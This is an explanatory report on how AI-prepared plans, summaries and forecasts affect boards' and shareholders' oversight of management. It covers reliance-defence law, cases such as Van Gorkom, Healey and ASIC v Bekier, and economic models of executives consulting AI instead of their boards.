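# How AI-prepared materials affect board oversight and shareholder scrutiny of management

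## How boards and shareholders check management

Corporate governance is the set of rules and practices through which a company's owners direct and check the people who run it. The owners of a large listed company are its shareholders, often many thousands of them, most of whom take no part in the business. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves or rejects management's largest proposals. The chief executive runs the company day to day with other senior managers. For most of their oversight, directors and shareholders depend on documents that management prepares, such as budgets, forecasts, valuations and progress reports. Managers and their staff have begun to produce some of these documents with AI systems such as large language models (programs that generate text, calculations and computer code from written instructions), and directors and investors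 have begun to read them with similar systems. Here, "AI-prepared material" means a plan, forecast, valuation, report or summary that an AI system entirely or largely wrote or calculated.

Managers need checking because they spend other people's money. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) begins with Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who in 1932 documented the separation of ownership from control in large corporations. This separation creates conflicts that include self-dealing (using the company's business for private gain), low effort, spending on perquisites, and growth or diversification beyond what serves shareholders. Berle and Means thought self-dealing was the central danger and looked to the law for a remedy. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) emphasized private arrangements such as financial incentives. Excessive growth is the most relevant conflict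 here, because an acquisition enlarges the company even when it doesn't benefit shareholders.

### The four steps of a decision

Why do organisations survive when the people who make the decisions bear little of the loss from bad ones? Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, answered that such organisations divide each important decision among different people. They distinguished four steps:

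- initiation: someone generates a proposal for using the organisation's resources;
- ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- implementation: someone carries out the chosen proposals;
- monitoring: someone measures how the responsible people performed, and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiating and implementing a decision as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They group ratifying and monitoring it as "decision control." The two are separate when no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. For example, a divisional head can approve her subordinates' proposals but still need approval for her own. Auditors apply the idea on a small scale when they recommend that the clerk who sends out bills should not also record customers' payments.

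At the top of a company, management proposes and carries out decisions, and the board approves and monitors them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding international standard revised in 2023, lists among the board's functions reviewing annual budgets and business plans, monitoring performance and overseeing major acquisitions. Some countries assign the monitoring to a separate supervisory board, while others have a single board made up of executives and non-executive directors, who do not work in the company's management.

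Shareholders oversee management less directly than the board does. They generally vote on board members, auditors, mergers and new share issues, and delegate other decisions because, as the OECD puts it, a company "cannot be managed by shareholder referendum". They can also question the board at general meetings, inspect certain company documents in some jurisdictions, sue when directors or managers violate their rights, and sell their shares. Fama and Jensen considered the share price a form of outside monitoring because it reflects what internal decisions imply for future cash flows. They called the takeover market a last resort.

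This division of labour leaves the people who approve a proposal knowing less about it than the people who wrote it. The gap between what management knows about the company and what directors or shareholders know is usually called information asymmetry. Fama and Jensen based their argument on specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. Large organisations let divisional managers initiate decisions because those managers hold such knowledge, but the difficulty of passing it on also hampers the board. Fama and Jensen did not expect boards to close the gap. They thought it natural that executives should be the most influential board members and, when the internal controls work well, should nominate the outside directors. As a safeguard, they proposed that boards include several senior managers and also seek information from lower ranks, so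 that directors hear more than one account of a proposal. The OECD recommends that non-executive directors have access to people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and to outside advice at the company's expense.

Fama and Jensen supported their theory by showing that large partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits have similar arrangements. This evidence concerns how organisations arrange decisions and does not measure how often a board catches a bad proposal.

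### One plan, from business unit to shareholders

Suppose a company's management wants to buy another business, the target, for 1,800m. It asks the board to approve the acquisition based on a forecast of the cash the target will generate under its new owner. The price is defensible if the forecast roughly holds, but shareholders will have overpaid if sales or savings fall well short. The OECD lists large acquisitions among the matters on which the interests of management and shareholders may diverge. In this report, "financial plan" means a forecast like this one, a budget, or any other investment case that management asks the board to approve.

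The plan starts in the business unit that would absorb the target. Its managers choose assumptions about how fast sales will grow, how many customers will stay after the change of owner, and how much the two businesses can save by sharing warehouses or staff. Much of the later checking depends on a person having chosen these assumptions for reasons that person can explain. For example, the unit's sales director may know that the target's largest customer contract comes up for renewal in the second year. This is what Fama and Jensen call specific information, and it may affect the growth figure without appearing beside it in the plan.

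The finance department turns the assumptions into yearly cash flows and a valuation, and has the first real opportunity to object. Its analysts can check whether the target has ever grown at the assumed rate and whether the company's previous acquisition produced the promised savings. An analyst who builds the calculation line by line can learn which assumption the valuation depends on most, and press the business unit for evidence to support it.

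The chief executive then decides whether to put the proposal forward. Doing so both ratifies a subordinate's idea and initiates a request to the board. The decision requires comparing the proposal with other uses of the same 1,800m, which could pay down debt, fund the company's own projects or go back to shareholders. Somebody has to ask what would have to go wrong for those alternatives to look better, but a chief executive who wants a larger company has a reason not to press the question.

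*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland and the software vendor Board Intelligence, describes the usual route of a board paper to the directors. An author drafts the paper and an executive sponsor answers for its content. The company secretary, who organises the board's meetings, then collects it into the board pack, the set of papers that directors receive beforehand. In some companies the secretary can send back a poor paper, but in others nobody in the secretary's team reviews the content. One participant in the institute's discussions said that reviewing is the sponsor's job, "which they don't have time to do generally". Only 56% of the organisations in the institute's data give authors a clear, detailed brief on what the board needs. Some of these checks were therefore nominal before anyone used AI.

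Directors now have to challenge the paper's assumptions and notice what it leaves out, which is harder. They can question a growth rate they see on the page, but they will ask about an unmentioned contract renewal only if industry experience, a talk with a manager or the memory of an earlier deal prompts them. Their legal duty of care requires them to inform themselves with reasonable diligence. If they approve the purchase, management carries it out and the board monitors the results. A year or two later, someone has to compare the target's actual sales and savings with the original forecast. Management usually prepares that comparison too, and it is of little use unless the company has kept the first version of the plan and its assumptions.

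Shareholders have the least information. They learn the price and management's stated reasons from the announcement, and later the results from the accounts. Company law and the company's own statutes determine whether they vote on the purchase. They analyze it largely by comparing management's promises with the accounts, and the company's returns with those of its competitors. If the comparisons are unfavorable, they can question the board, vote against directors or go to court.

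### How much directors can read

Non-executive directors check management part-time, and they have a lot to read. Pantelides puts the average board pack at 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. She estimates that reading it takes seven to twenty hours, not including time for making notes or cross-checking figures. Directors spend about four hours, according to reports she describes as anecdotal, which works out to about 65 seconds a page.

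Van Gaver's *In the boardroom, size matters* reports a similar reading time, an average of just under four hours per pack, from an older survey by Board Intelligence and Cambridge Judge Business School. Van Gaver put the limit for reading with comprehension at 30 pages an hour. At that pace, a director would finish 120 of the average pack's 220 pages in four hours. In the acquisition case, a forecast with appendices might run to 30 pages, which would get about 33 minutes if directors spread four hours evenly over the pack. They would presumably spend longer on a purchase of 1,800m, leaving less time for other items.

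These numbers deserve some caution. Board Intelligence sells software and services for improving board papers, so it has an interest in finding that packs are too long. The recent data come from organisations that chose to use its assessment tool and cost calculator. Only 50 people answered van Gaver's survey, of whom 72% were company secretaries and 10% were non-executive directors, so his reading-time figure may largely reflect other people's impressions of directors. American figures point the same way, but Board Intelligence also worked on the Society for Corporate Governance report they come from. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) summarises that report, in which directors can receive between 300 and more than 500 pages across board and committee meetings in a short period. Half of the organisations had heard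 from directors within two years that the materials were too long. The finding that packs exceed the time available for them seems well supported, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Length also affects what directors can find. People who write board papers without knowing what the board wants include everything, which one finance chief described to Pantelides's team as "saturation bombing". In the institute's research, 54% of respondents said that the key messages in their packs were buried, and 63% lacked confidence that directors had fully read and digested the pack. If a company discloses the contract renewal on page 174, the board may be no better informed than if the company had left it out.

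### Four uses of AI

AI enters this process at four different points, with different people in charge of it:

- Management produces the plan with AI. A system proposes assumptions, builds the forecast or drafts the investment case.
- Staff condense the plan for the board with AI. A system shortens a long report into a board paper, or writes its executive summary.
- Directors read with AI. A system summarises the pack, searches it or suggests questions to ask.
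- Investors analyse disclosures with AI. A system works through the announcements and accounts that the company publishes.

Each use affects a different check. If an AI system proposes the growth rate, there may be no sales director who chose it and can defend it. Pantelides insists that the executive who presents a paper is responsible for its content, however it was produced, and quotes a company secretary: "It still needs to be management's view." But an executive who didn't choose a figure has to do separate work to take responsibility for it, and can sign off a forecast without doing that work. The OECD already asks directors to learn about the possible shortcomings of complex risk models their company relies on. Directors have the same need when an ordinary investment paper includes a forecast from an AI system.

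Condensing a report changes how much of management's assumptions the board sees, but not the assumptions themselves. If a summary drops a caveat about customer losses, directors will find the omission hard to notice unless they go back to the full report. A director who uses AI to summarize a paper can check the summary against the original, which is in the same board pack. Investors can't check against management's internal forecast because they never receive it.

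Surveys often combine these uses. Governance Intelligence reports that 10% of organisations use AI tools "to prepare, compile or distribute board materials or document meetings", a category that includes both drafting an investment case and taking minutes. Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, a survey of Society for Corporate Governance members from March and April 2026, describes AI use for board purposes as comparatively new and uneven.

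### Two opposed expectations

In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, written with Marlen Heide of the World Economic Forum, Jørgensen (2026) expects AI to make board oversight better informed. Boards have relied on management to define the information they receive, but AI gives directors analytical capabilities that used to sit within management. This should reduce information asymmetry, and boards could spend less of their meetings conveying information and more time questioning management. Jørgensen also suggests that courts, regulators and investors may come to judge directors by what they could have found out with the tools available. In the acquisition case, a non-executive director could test the forecast at half the assumed growth rate the evening before the meeting, instead of asking the finance department and waiting for an answer.

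AI-prepared materials may instead weaken checks on management while appearing to improve them. Andrew Likierman, a professor at London Business School, described two ways this could happen in an interview with Board Intelligence. If every director reads the same AI summary, they may all form the same first impression. Directors may also cover a lot of material quickly and feel informed without having questioned any of it. The article gives the example of a director who skims summaries of ten agenda items in an hour and then lacks the depth to spot a flawed assumption. In Fama and Jensen's scheme, ratification protects shareholders because someone other than the proposer reviews the proposal. If similar AI systems draft and review a plan, the review may repeat the draft's mistakes.

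Both expectations reach the public partly through Board Intelligence, which employs Jørgensen and sells AI tools to boards. Neither is backed by measurements. They differ over what directors will do with the hours they save, and both depend on what information the directors' AI system is given. A system that reads only the board pack can flag that the acquisition paper has no section on customer contracts, but it cannot supply the largest contract's renewal date unless somebody gives it that contract.

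## What courts expect of directors who rely on prepared material

If the board approves the acquisition and the target's largest customer leaves in the second year, the directors have not necessarily broken the law, even if the company loses most of the 1,800m. Courts mostly examine how a board reached its decision and leave the commercial merits to the board. The duty of care therefore concerns how diligently directors inform themselves, and a director can breach it by carelessly approving a good acquisition. American courts also apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors without a personal interest in a decision made it in good faith and on an informed basis.

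No director can verify a whole acquisition forecast alone, so company law has a reliance defence, which protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, employees or competent advisers. Legislators wrote these provisions assuming that people would supply the information.

### Can AI output qualify for the reliance defence?

The best-known version is section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, because most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware. It fully protects a director from liability under these conditions:

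- The director relied on the material in good faith.
- The material was either a record of the corporation, or information, an opinion, a report or a statement that someone presented to it.
- The presenter was an officer or employee, a board committee, or "any other person".
- If the presenter was such an "other person", the director reasonably believed the matter lay within that person's professional or expert competence, and the corporation chose the person with reasonable care.

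In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a severance payment at Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to defeat a board's defence that it relied on an expert. They can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the advice, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a committee, so it would have to count as an "other person". Delaware's statutory definition of a person includes companies and partnerships but does not mention software. The system's developer is a company, but it has never seen the target's customer contracts and gives no opinion on them. *Rethinking board oversight*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, concludes more generally that statutory provisions on reliance and delegation "do not contemplate the use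 of AI". A lawyer might argue that a forecast becomes a record of the corporation once someone saves it on the corporation's system. That argument would extend the protection to almost any file, and the director would still have to show good faith.

The more realistic route to the defence is through the finance chief, who presents the forecast as management's own work. Under the wording of section 141(e), this is a report from an officer, and the conditions about competence and careful selection apply only to other persons. Directors who had good reason to trust their finance chief therefore appear to have the defence even if a language model chose the growth rate. They can't safely rely on the model directly. The American law firm Goodwin (2026) advises that untested AI output cannot replace the board's independent judgment, and that directors who inform themselves through AI must also be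 reasonably informed about it. In practice, a person needs to examine the system's output before it reaches the board.

British law reaches a similar position without an equivalent of section 141(e). The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). Under section 174, a court compares the director with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge and experience expected in that role, and raises the standard if the director has more. A former investment banker on the board must therefore use that experience when reading an acquisition forecast. Directors may delegate, but the High Court held in *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), after one trader's losses caused Barings Bank to collapse, that they must still supervise the people they delegate to. Board Intelligence's *Section 172 in the age of AI*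 raises the question of whether a director who prepares from an AI summary is still exercising independent judgment. Section 173 doesn't prevent directors from taking advice, so the answer probably depends on whether the director forms their own view or simply adopts the summary's conclusions.

Australia's Corporations Act has a duty of care in section 180(1) and a reliance provision in section 189. The reliance provision is stricter than Delaware's in that a court presumes reliance was reasonable only if the director independently assessed the information, taking into account what the director knew about the company and how complex its business was. Section 189 does not protect a director who accepts a growth rate without considering whether it makes sense, whether a person or a machine produced it.

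### Missing documents, misread accounts and absent reports

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board had almost nothing to read. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. The board approved the sale in September 1980 after a meeting of about two hours, at which Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. Most directors had not known what the meeting was about. They had no valuation study, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. The finance chief, Donald Romans, told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. But he had calculated whether a buyer could finance the purchase from the company's own cash flow, and had not tried to value the company.

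The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent, even though the price was well above the market price of the shares. The directors invoked section 141(e), but the court held that a report must deserve good-faith reliance, "not blind" reliance, and that neither man's remarks did. Van Gorkom did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing, and Romans had not seen it. A few reasonable questions would have exposed this. The ruling matters for AI-prepared plans because the directors had officers to present the figures to them, and still lost the defence because those officers didn't understand what they were presenting.

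The financial risk to American directors shrank after 1986, when Delaware began to let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care alone. Most large companies adopted one. Careless approval still matters in court, for example when shareholders ask a judge to stop a merger, but it seldom costs American directors money.

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the board of Centro Properties, an Australian shopping-centre owner, had approved annual accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The directors had relied on the finance staff and on the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, who had also missed the error. Justice John Middleton found that the directors had breached their duties, because they knew enough about the company's borrowing to notice the mistake if they had read the accounts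 carefully, and approving the accounts was their own task. When the directors complained that they had received too much paper, he replied that a board can control the information it receives. He later imposed no fine or disqualification on the non-executive directors, so the main consequence for them was damage to their reputations.

Two other Delaware cases concern boards that never asked for the information. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid out about $250m because of its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system. He set a high bar for liability. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* summarises the doctrine as meaning that directors may face personal liability only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.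 In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an oversight claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee or regular process for learning of them. Delaware treats this kind of failure as disloyalty, so a clause in the company's charter does not shield directors from liability for it.

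Goodwin applies this oversight duty to the AI tools that select and frame what directors see. Suppose Blue Bell's managers had given every test result to an AI tool that condensed them into a monthly board paper. The company would then have had a reporting system, which is most of what *Caremark* requires, but the directors might still not have learned about the listeria if the tool left it out and nobody checked.

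### The Star casino case

*ASIC v Bekier*, decided by Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia on 5 March 2026, is the fullest recent treatment of what directors must do with their papers. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, had sued eleven directors and officers of Star Entertainment Group, a listed casino operator, for breaches of section 180(1).

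Suncity was Star's largest junket, a business that brings high-spending gamblers to a casino. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) puts Star's turnover from Suncity at about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, up from A$2.1 billion two years earlier. Suncity had its own gaming room at Star, Salon 95, and was reported to have links to crime. Customers also paid for gambling with China UnionPay cards at National Australia Bank terminals, although UnionPay prohibited this. Star disguised the practice in misleading statements to the bank.

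Several executives knew about these problems, but the board heard little about them. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, was the "key point of contact" between the board and management, a phrase that *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026) quotes from Lee's earlier findings. Paula Martin was general counsel and company secretary, and later also chief risk officer. Gregory Hawkins, who ran the Sydney casino, admitted that he attended board meetings in July 2018 and August 2019 without telling the directors what he knew about the conduct of Suncity's representatives in Salon 95.

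Star's directors received board packs that ran to hundreds of pages. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes Justice Lee on how packs have grown from "a modest bundle of papers designed to assist judgment" into something resembling "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. He thought such packs served officially to inform the board and unofficially to protect their preparers from criticism. Directors respond by reading what looks central, scanning the rest and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming.

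That assumption was wrong at Star. Mondaq's *Star decision* recounts that the board papers largely portrayed a functioning compliance programme, and that references buried in appendices were not sufficient disclosure. Justice Lee found that Bekier had failed to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls, to manage the risks of Salon 95, and to escalate the UnionPay problem to the board. He rejected ASIC's claims about Bekier's approval of more credit for two junket customers and his handling of another business associate. He upheld all three contraventions that ASIC had alleged against Martin, finding that she had failed to inform and advise the board properly about Suncity, had been involved in misleading the bank, and had not told the board that the bank had been misled.

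Justice Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* attributes the outcome to the directors' entitlement to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to bring material risks to them. Some of the relevant facts were in the board packs, but they were either in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. ASIC couldn't show that the directors should have discovered the rest themselves, because nothing had happened to make trusting management unreasonable.

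Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026) reproduces the judgment's catchwords, the official list of topics at its head, which include a further point of law that helped the seven directors. An officer's failure to take a step is irrelevant if a reasonable officer would have taken it only with additional information that the actual officer never had. The directors therefore could not be at fault for failing to act on information nobody had given them, unless ASIC proved that they should have asked for it.

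Centro's directors in *Healey* knew about the maturing debts and approved accounts that contradicted what they knew, whereas Star's directors in *Bekier* received a reassuring picture, with the contrary evidence scattered or missing. In the acquisition case, overlooking an implausible growth rate printed in the plan would resemble the error in *Healey*. Overlooking a contract renewal omitted from the plan would be closer to *Bekier*, where the directors escaped liability.

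In the penalty judgment, Lee criticised the directors, writing that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors applying an enquiring mind. He added that the dismissal of the case against them depended on how ASIC had framed it and did not endorse the board's practices. Legal commentators have therefore read the ruling as showing that the directors narrowly avoided liability. LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, concludes that boards can rely on management only until obvious warning signs require them to ask harder questions.

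In June 2026, the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and barred him from managing corporations for six years, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and barred her for seven years. Both must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. Hawkins and Harry Theodore, the former finance chief, had admitted breaches before the trial and received much smaller penalties. Hawkins was ordered to pay A$180,000 and barred for eighteen months, while Theodore was ordered to pay A$60,000 and barred for nine months. Bekier and Martin filed notices of appeal on 14 July 2026, so a higher court may change the findings against them. ASIC has said it will not appeal the dismissal of its case against the non-executives.

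Rulings like these are good evidence of the standard courts apply, but a poor guide to how often boards fall short of it. Justice Lee found that four of the eleven Star defendants broke the law, but a general failure rate can't be inferred from one company that a regulator chose to sue after a scandal. Boards that approve a bad forecast but are lucky in the outcome never reach court. Being cleared also doesn't show that a director did the job well, since Justice Lee found the oversight of the other seven poor.

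### Justice Lee's remarks on AI

In response to the argument that risks were buried in the packs, Justice Lee considered whether AI could help directors read them. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as the first in Australia to deal with AI use in a board setting. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), an anonymous website, the main passage on AI is at paragraphs 390 to 396 of the judgment, with a restatement at paragraph 1956.

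AICD quotes him as saying that it "would be jejune to deny" that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He saw considerable potential in this and thought that principled and transparent use could relieve some of the overload. But he also said that "analysing and understanding information provided by management is a core function of a board", and in his view this remains so even if the way directors read changes. According to the catchwords, technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace human judgment".

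*The unread board pack* (2026), a summary by the Australian law firm Maddocks, gives Justice Lee's remarks in more detail. An AI summary is no substitute for carefully reading and questioning the papers, and using AI badly may increase a director's legal exposure. Directors cannot delegate ethical reasoning and judgment to a machine. Boards should govern AI use openly through formal policies that also cover management's use of AI to create the packs. Justice Lee also said that management's papers must be comprehensive but still digestible for a director who doesn't use AI. A company therefore can't justify a 700-page pack by saying that directors have software to summarise it.

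Justice Lee's findings did not depend on his remarks about AI. ASIC filed its claim in December 2022, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the case depended on what executives had told the board in the preceding years and what directors had done with that information. The remarks about AI are therefore obiter dicta, which later judges may find persuasive but need not follow. His point that overload is no excuse has firmer support because it continues the reasoning of *Healey*.

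Because the remarks are general, law firms have drawn different advice from them. Maddocks sees "no clear pathway" for directors to use AI in carrying out their duties, and warns of significant risk for anyone who relies on it alone. Ashurst is more optimistic and says boards may find legitimate ways to use AI on long board packs, as long as they engage with the material and adopt formal policies. Both firms consider a director who reads only the summary to be at risk, but they differ over one who reads the summary first and then turns to the pages that seem to matter.

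It is also unclear how much reading is enough. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Using AI in the Boardroom* advises that a summary does not replace a director's review of all board materials. But according to Mondaq's *The art and science of company minutes*, Justice Lee observed that no rational person can evaluate every page of extensive materials before each meeting. The two positions are compatible only if the board makes the pack shorter, which boards should do under both *Healey* and *Bekier*. A director who accepts an unreadable pack and summarises it privately has skipped that step.

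Maddocks suggests that Justice Lee's caution partly reflects the weakness of current AI models in reasoning and judgment. Better models would not remove the rule, because older cases applied it to directors who relied on human experts. Centro's directors relied on professional accountants and a major audit firm, and Justice Middleton still required them to read the accounts. A director with a very accurate AI summary would be in roughly the same position as one advised by an excellent accountant. The director would have reason to be more confident but would still have to understand what the board was approving.

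Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed the ruling in his lecture *Directors' Duties in the AI Era*. According to Lawyers Weekly's *AI regulation lag no excuse*, he quoted Justice Lee's view that non-executives cannot substitute management's advice for "their own attention and examination" of an important matter that belongs to the board. He also urged directors to keep asking probing questions about AI. The lecture is not legally binding, but it is some evidence that senior Australian judges consider the existing duties sufficient for the new tools.

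### Who analysed the plan?

The cases allow directors to rely on management because management is supposed to have done the analysis. Suppose an analyst valuing an acquisition target copies in a language model's forecast of 9% annual sales growth. The finance chief presents the result, and the plan leaves out the fact that the target's largest customer contract expires in the second year. When a director asks why 9% is realistic, the finance chief gives a fluent answer about market trends that also came from the model.

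The directors are probably safe. They relied in good faith on an officer speaking about her own field, and they asked a sensible question. An Australian court would want to see that they had made an independent assessment, and the question may help to show this. On the reasoning in *Bekier*, the court would not expect them to act on a contract they had never heard of. Their position may even be stronger if they don't know that a model produced the forecast, since knowing could have given them a reason to ask more. Awkwardly, this rewards a board for not asking how management prepares its papers. Justice Lee's call for transparent use would remove that reward, but no court in the cases described here has yet had to enforce it.

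The finance chief is more exposed than the directors, because an executive without a seat on the board cannot invoke section 141(e) or section 189, which protect directors. But she never learned about the contract, so she has concealed nothing. The sales director knew about it, and nobody asked him. Bekier, by contrast, had the KPMG report, and Martin "knew of a miscellany of alarming information" and did not report it to the board, according to the penalty judgment quoted by ASIC. To hold the finance chief liable, a court would have to find that a reasonable finance chief would have questioned the model's figure and gone to the sales department. Section 180(1) allows that finding because it holds officers to the standard of a reasonable person with the same responsibilities, but such a lapse is harder to prove than a failure to pass on bad news.

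When AI prepares board material, directors and management can therefore both have a lawful excuse for not knowing about a problem. Management didn't know because it hadn't done the work that would have revealed the problem, so it didn't tell the directors.

The usual approach, set out in Pantelides's guidance, is to hold the executive who presents a paper responsible for it. This is a sound rule for assigning blame. It requires no new law, is consistent with *Van Gorkom*, gives directors someone to question, and prevents the executive from blaming the software.

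An executive's sign-off is less dependable as a check on the plan, because a busy executive can sign without examining the assumptions. The threat of a penalty should encourage executives to find the time, but penalties can take years to arrive. Hawkins first kept the board uninformed in July 2018 and was penalized in February 2025, and the Bekier and Martin cases are still under appeal. An executive who believes the forecast has little reason to think about a lawsuit that might come seven years later.

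The answer works better if directors test whether the presenter has considered the figures. Bell Gully's *Directors' duties* notes that New Zealand's Supreme Court requires "a conscious turning of the mind" to a matter before directors can claim the protection of the business judgment rule. A board could ask the same of its executives. In the acquisition case, directors could ask the finance chief what she changed in the model's draft, why she believes in 9% and not 6%, and which customers the growth depends on. If she can't answer, *Van Gorkom* suggests that the board should not rely on her report.

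A convincing answer to a director's question is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the system that wrote the forecast can also write the answers defending it. Directors would learn more by following Fama and Jensen's advice and asking one of the questions of someone lower in the company who did not work on the paper. The sales director, for example, knows when the contract expires even if the plan doesn't mention it.

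## What economic models predict when executives and boards use AI

Economists have used small mathematical models for decades to study why a chief executive would tell the board about a problem when the board might hold it against her, and some have recently added AI to these models. The models show what self-interested people would do under stated assumptions. They don't measure how boards actually behave, so their predictions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

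### Why a strict board may hear less

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision through better information. The board has formal authority over the 1,800m acquisition. If directors can't judge the forecast and follow management's recommendation, the chief executive has the real authority.

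In one model, a principal and an agent, here the board and the chief executive, separately try to find out which projects are worthwhile. If the board finds out, it picks the project it prefers. If only the chief executive finds out, the board accepts her recommendation. If neither does, nothing goes ahead, because a project picked blindly would probably lose money. Suppose the board succeeds 20% of the time and the chief executive 80%. The board then chooses the project in 20% of cases, the chief executive effectively chooses it in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and no project goes ahead in the remaining 16%.

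A better-informed board overrules the executive more often. This protects shareholders but gives her less reason to look for good projects. If the board's chance of being informed rises from 20% to 50%, what the executive learns can affect the outcome in only 50% of cases, down from 80%.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira applied similar reasoning to boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. She has to share information to get useful advice, but that information also makes it easier for them to interfere with her plans. A strict board may therefore learn less than a friendly one, and shareholders can be better off with directors who are somewhat sympathetic to management. Ferreira describes some entrenchment (protection of the chief executive from dismissal) as "the price firms pay for information".

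### Ferreira and Li's model

Ferreira and Li (2026) add AI to this trade-off in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper last revised in August 2026. They describe it as the first formal analysis of AI's effect on corporate boards.

The chief executive finds and assesses deals. Finding one takes effort c. Each deal has a difficulty x, and she has knowledge z. Both are between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and nobody can observe either. She assesses the deal correctly if x is no greater than z. A correct assessment earns the company 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. Because x and z follow the same distribution, she is right half the time.

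She then checks her work and learns whether it is correct. If it is wrong, she can go ahead anyway, ask an AI system, or take the deal to the board. Directors can solve any problem in this model, but helping her distracts them from other duties, which destroys one unit of output with probability η. The expected value of their help is therefore 1 − η.

A chief executive who asks for help also reveals that she failed. Average knowledge is 1/3 among chief executives who fail, compared with 2/3 among those who succeed and 1/2 for a new appointee. A board that cares only about shareholders would therefore replace any chief executive who asks, and she would lose B, the private benefit of holding the job.

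Shareholders foresee this and have two ways to influence her. They choose the monitoring intensity π, the probability that the board will be willing to dismiss her, by appointing more or less independent directors. They also have the board offer her a bonus w if the deal succeeds. Without AI, a chief executive who has failed asks for help only if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B.

The executive will ask the board for help only if the expected bonus from that help, plus the expected value of keeping her job, is at least as much as she gets by staying quiet, which is the job for certain and no bonus. This requires π ≤ (1 − η)w/B, which limits how strict the board can be. Shareholders could make a stricter board acceptable to her by raising the bonus, but they would also have to pay the higher bonus when she needs no help. In the paper's main case, shareholders set the bonus at 2c, just enough to make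 looking for deals worthwhile, and choose the strictest board that she will still consult.

Ferreira and Li illustrate this with η = 0.4, B = 0.048 and c = 0.02. The bonus is then 0.04 and π is 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.048 = 0.5, so a chief executive who asks for help has a 50% chance of losing her job. They used these values to draw graphs and did not estimate them from real companies.

### What AI changes

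The model includes AI in two ways. As a tool, AI multiplies her knowledge z by α, so she is right whenever a problem's difficulty x is at most αz. Her failure rate is 1/(2α), which falls from one half to one third if α rises from 1 to 1.5. As an independent solver, AI can handle any problem of difficulty up to √κ on its own.

When α = 1 and κ = 0.36, AI acts only as a solver. It can solve 60% of all deals, because √0.36 = 0.6, but only 36% of the deals she fails on, which tend to be harder. She fails on a deal of difficulty x with probability x. Adding this up over all difficulties gives her overall failure rate, 0.5. Adding it up only to 0.6, the hardest difficulty the AI can solve, gives 0.6²/2 = 0.18, so the AI solves 0.18/0.5 = 36% of her failures. Neither can solve the remaining 0.5 × 0.64 = 32% of all deals.

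Without AI, she needed the board's help on half of her deals. With it, only 32% are beyond both her and the AI, so she has less reason to consult directors. She can't tell in advance which deals those are, however, because Ferreira and Li assume that she has no time to check the AI's answer. She has to choose between the two sources of help. The board is the better adviser, worth 0.6 against the AI's 0.36, but consulting the AI is private. Her condition for going to the board becomes

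(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B.

Under the old terms, going to the board is worth 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.048 to her, and going to the AI is worth 0.0144 + 0.048 = 0.0624, so she would choose the AI. The company would get the weaker advice, and the board would never hear about the deal.

To keep the chief executive talking to the board, shareholders have to choose a friendlier one. The new solution is a bonus of w = 2c/(1 + κ), or about 0.029, and π = (1 − η − κ)w/B, or about 0.15. A chief executive who fails now keeps her job 85% of the time instead of 50%. The bonus is lower because AI gives her a second chance at earning it, so she needs less encouragement to look for deals. The smaller bonus also gives her less to gain from the board's advice, so shareholders have to relax monitoring further. If the bonus had stayed at 0.04, π would have fallen only to 0.2.

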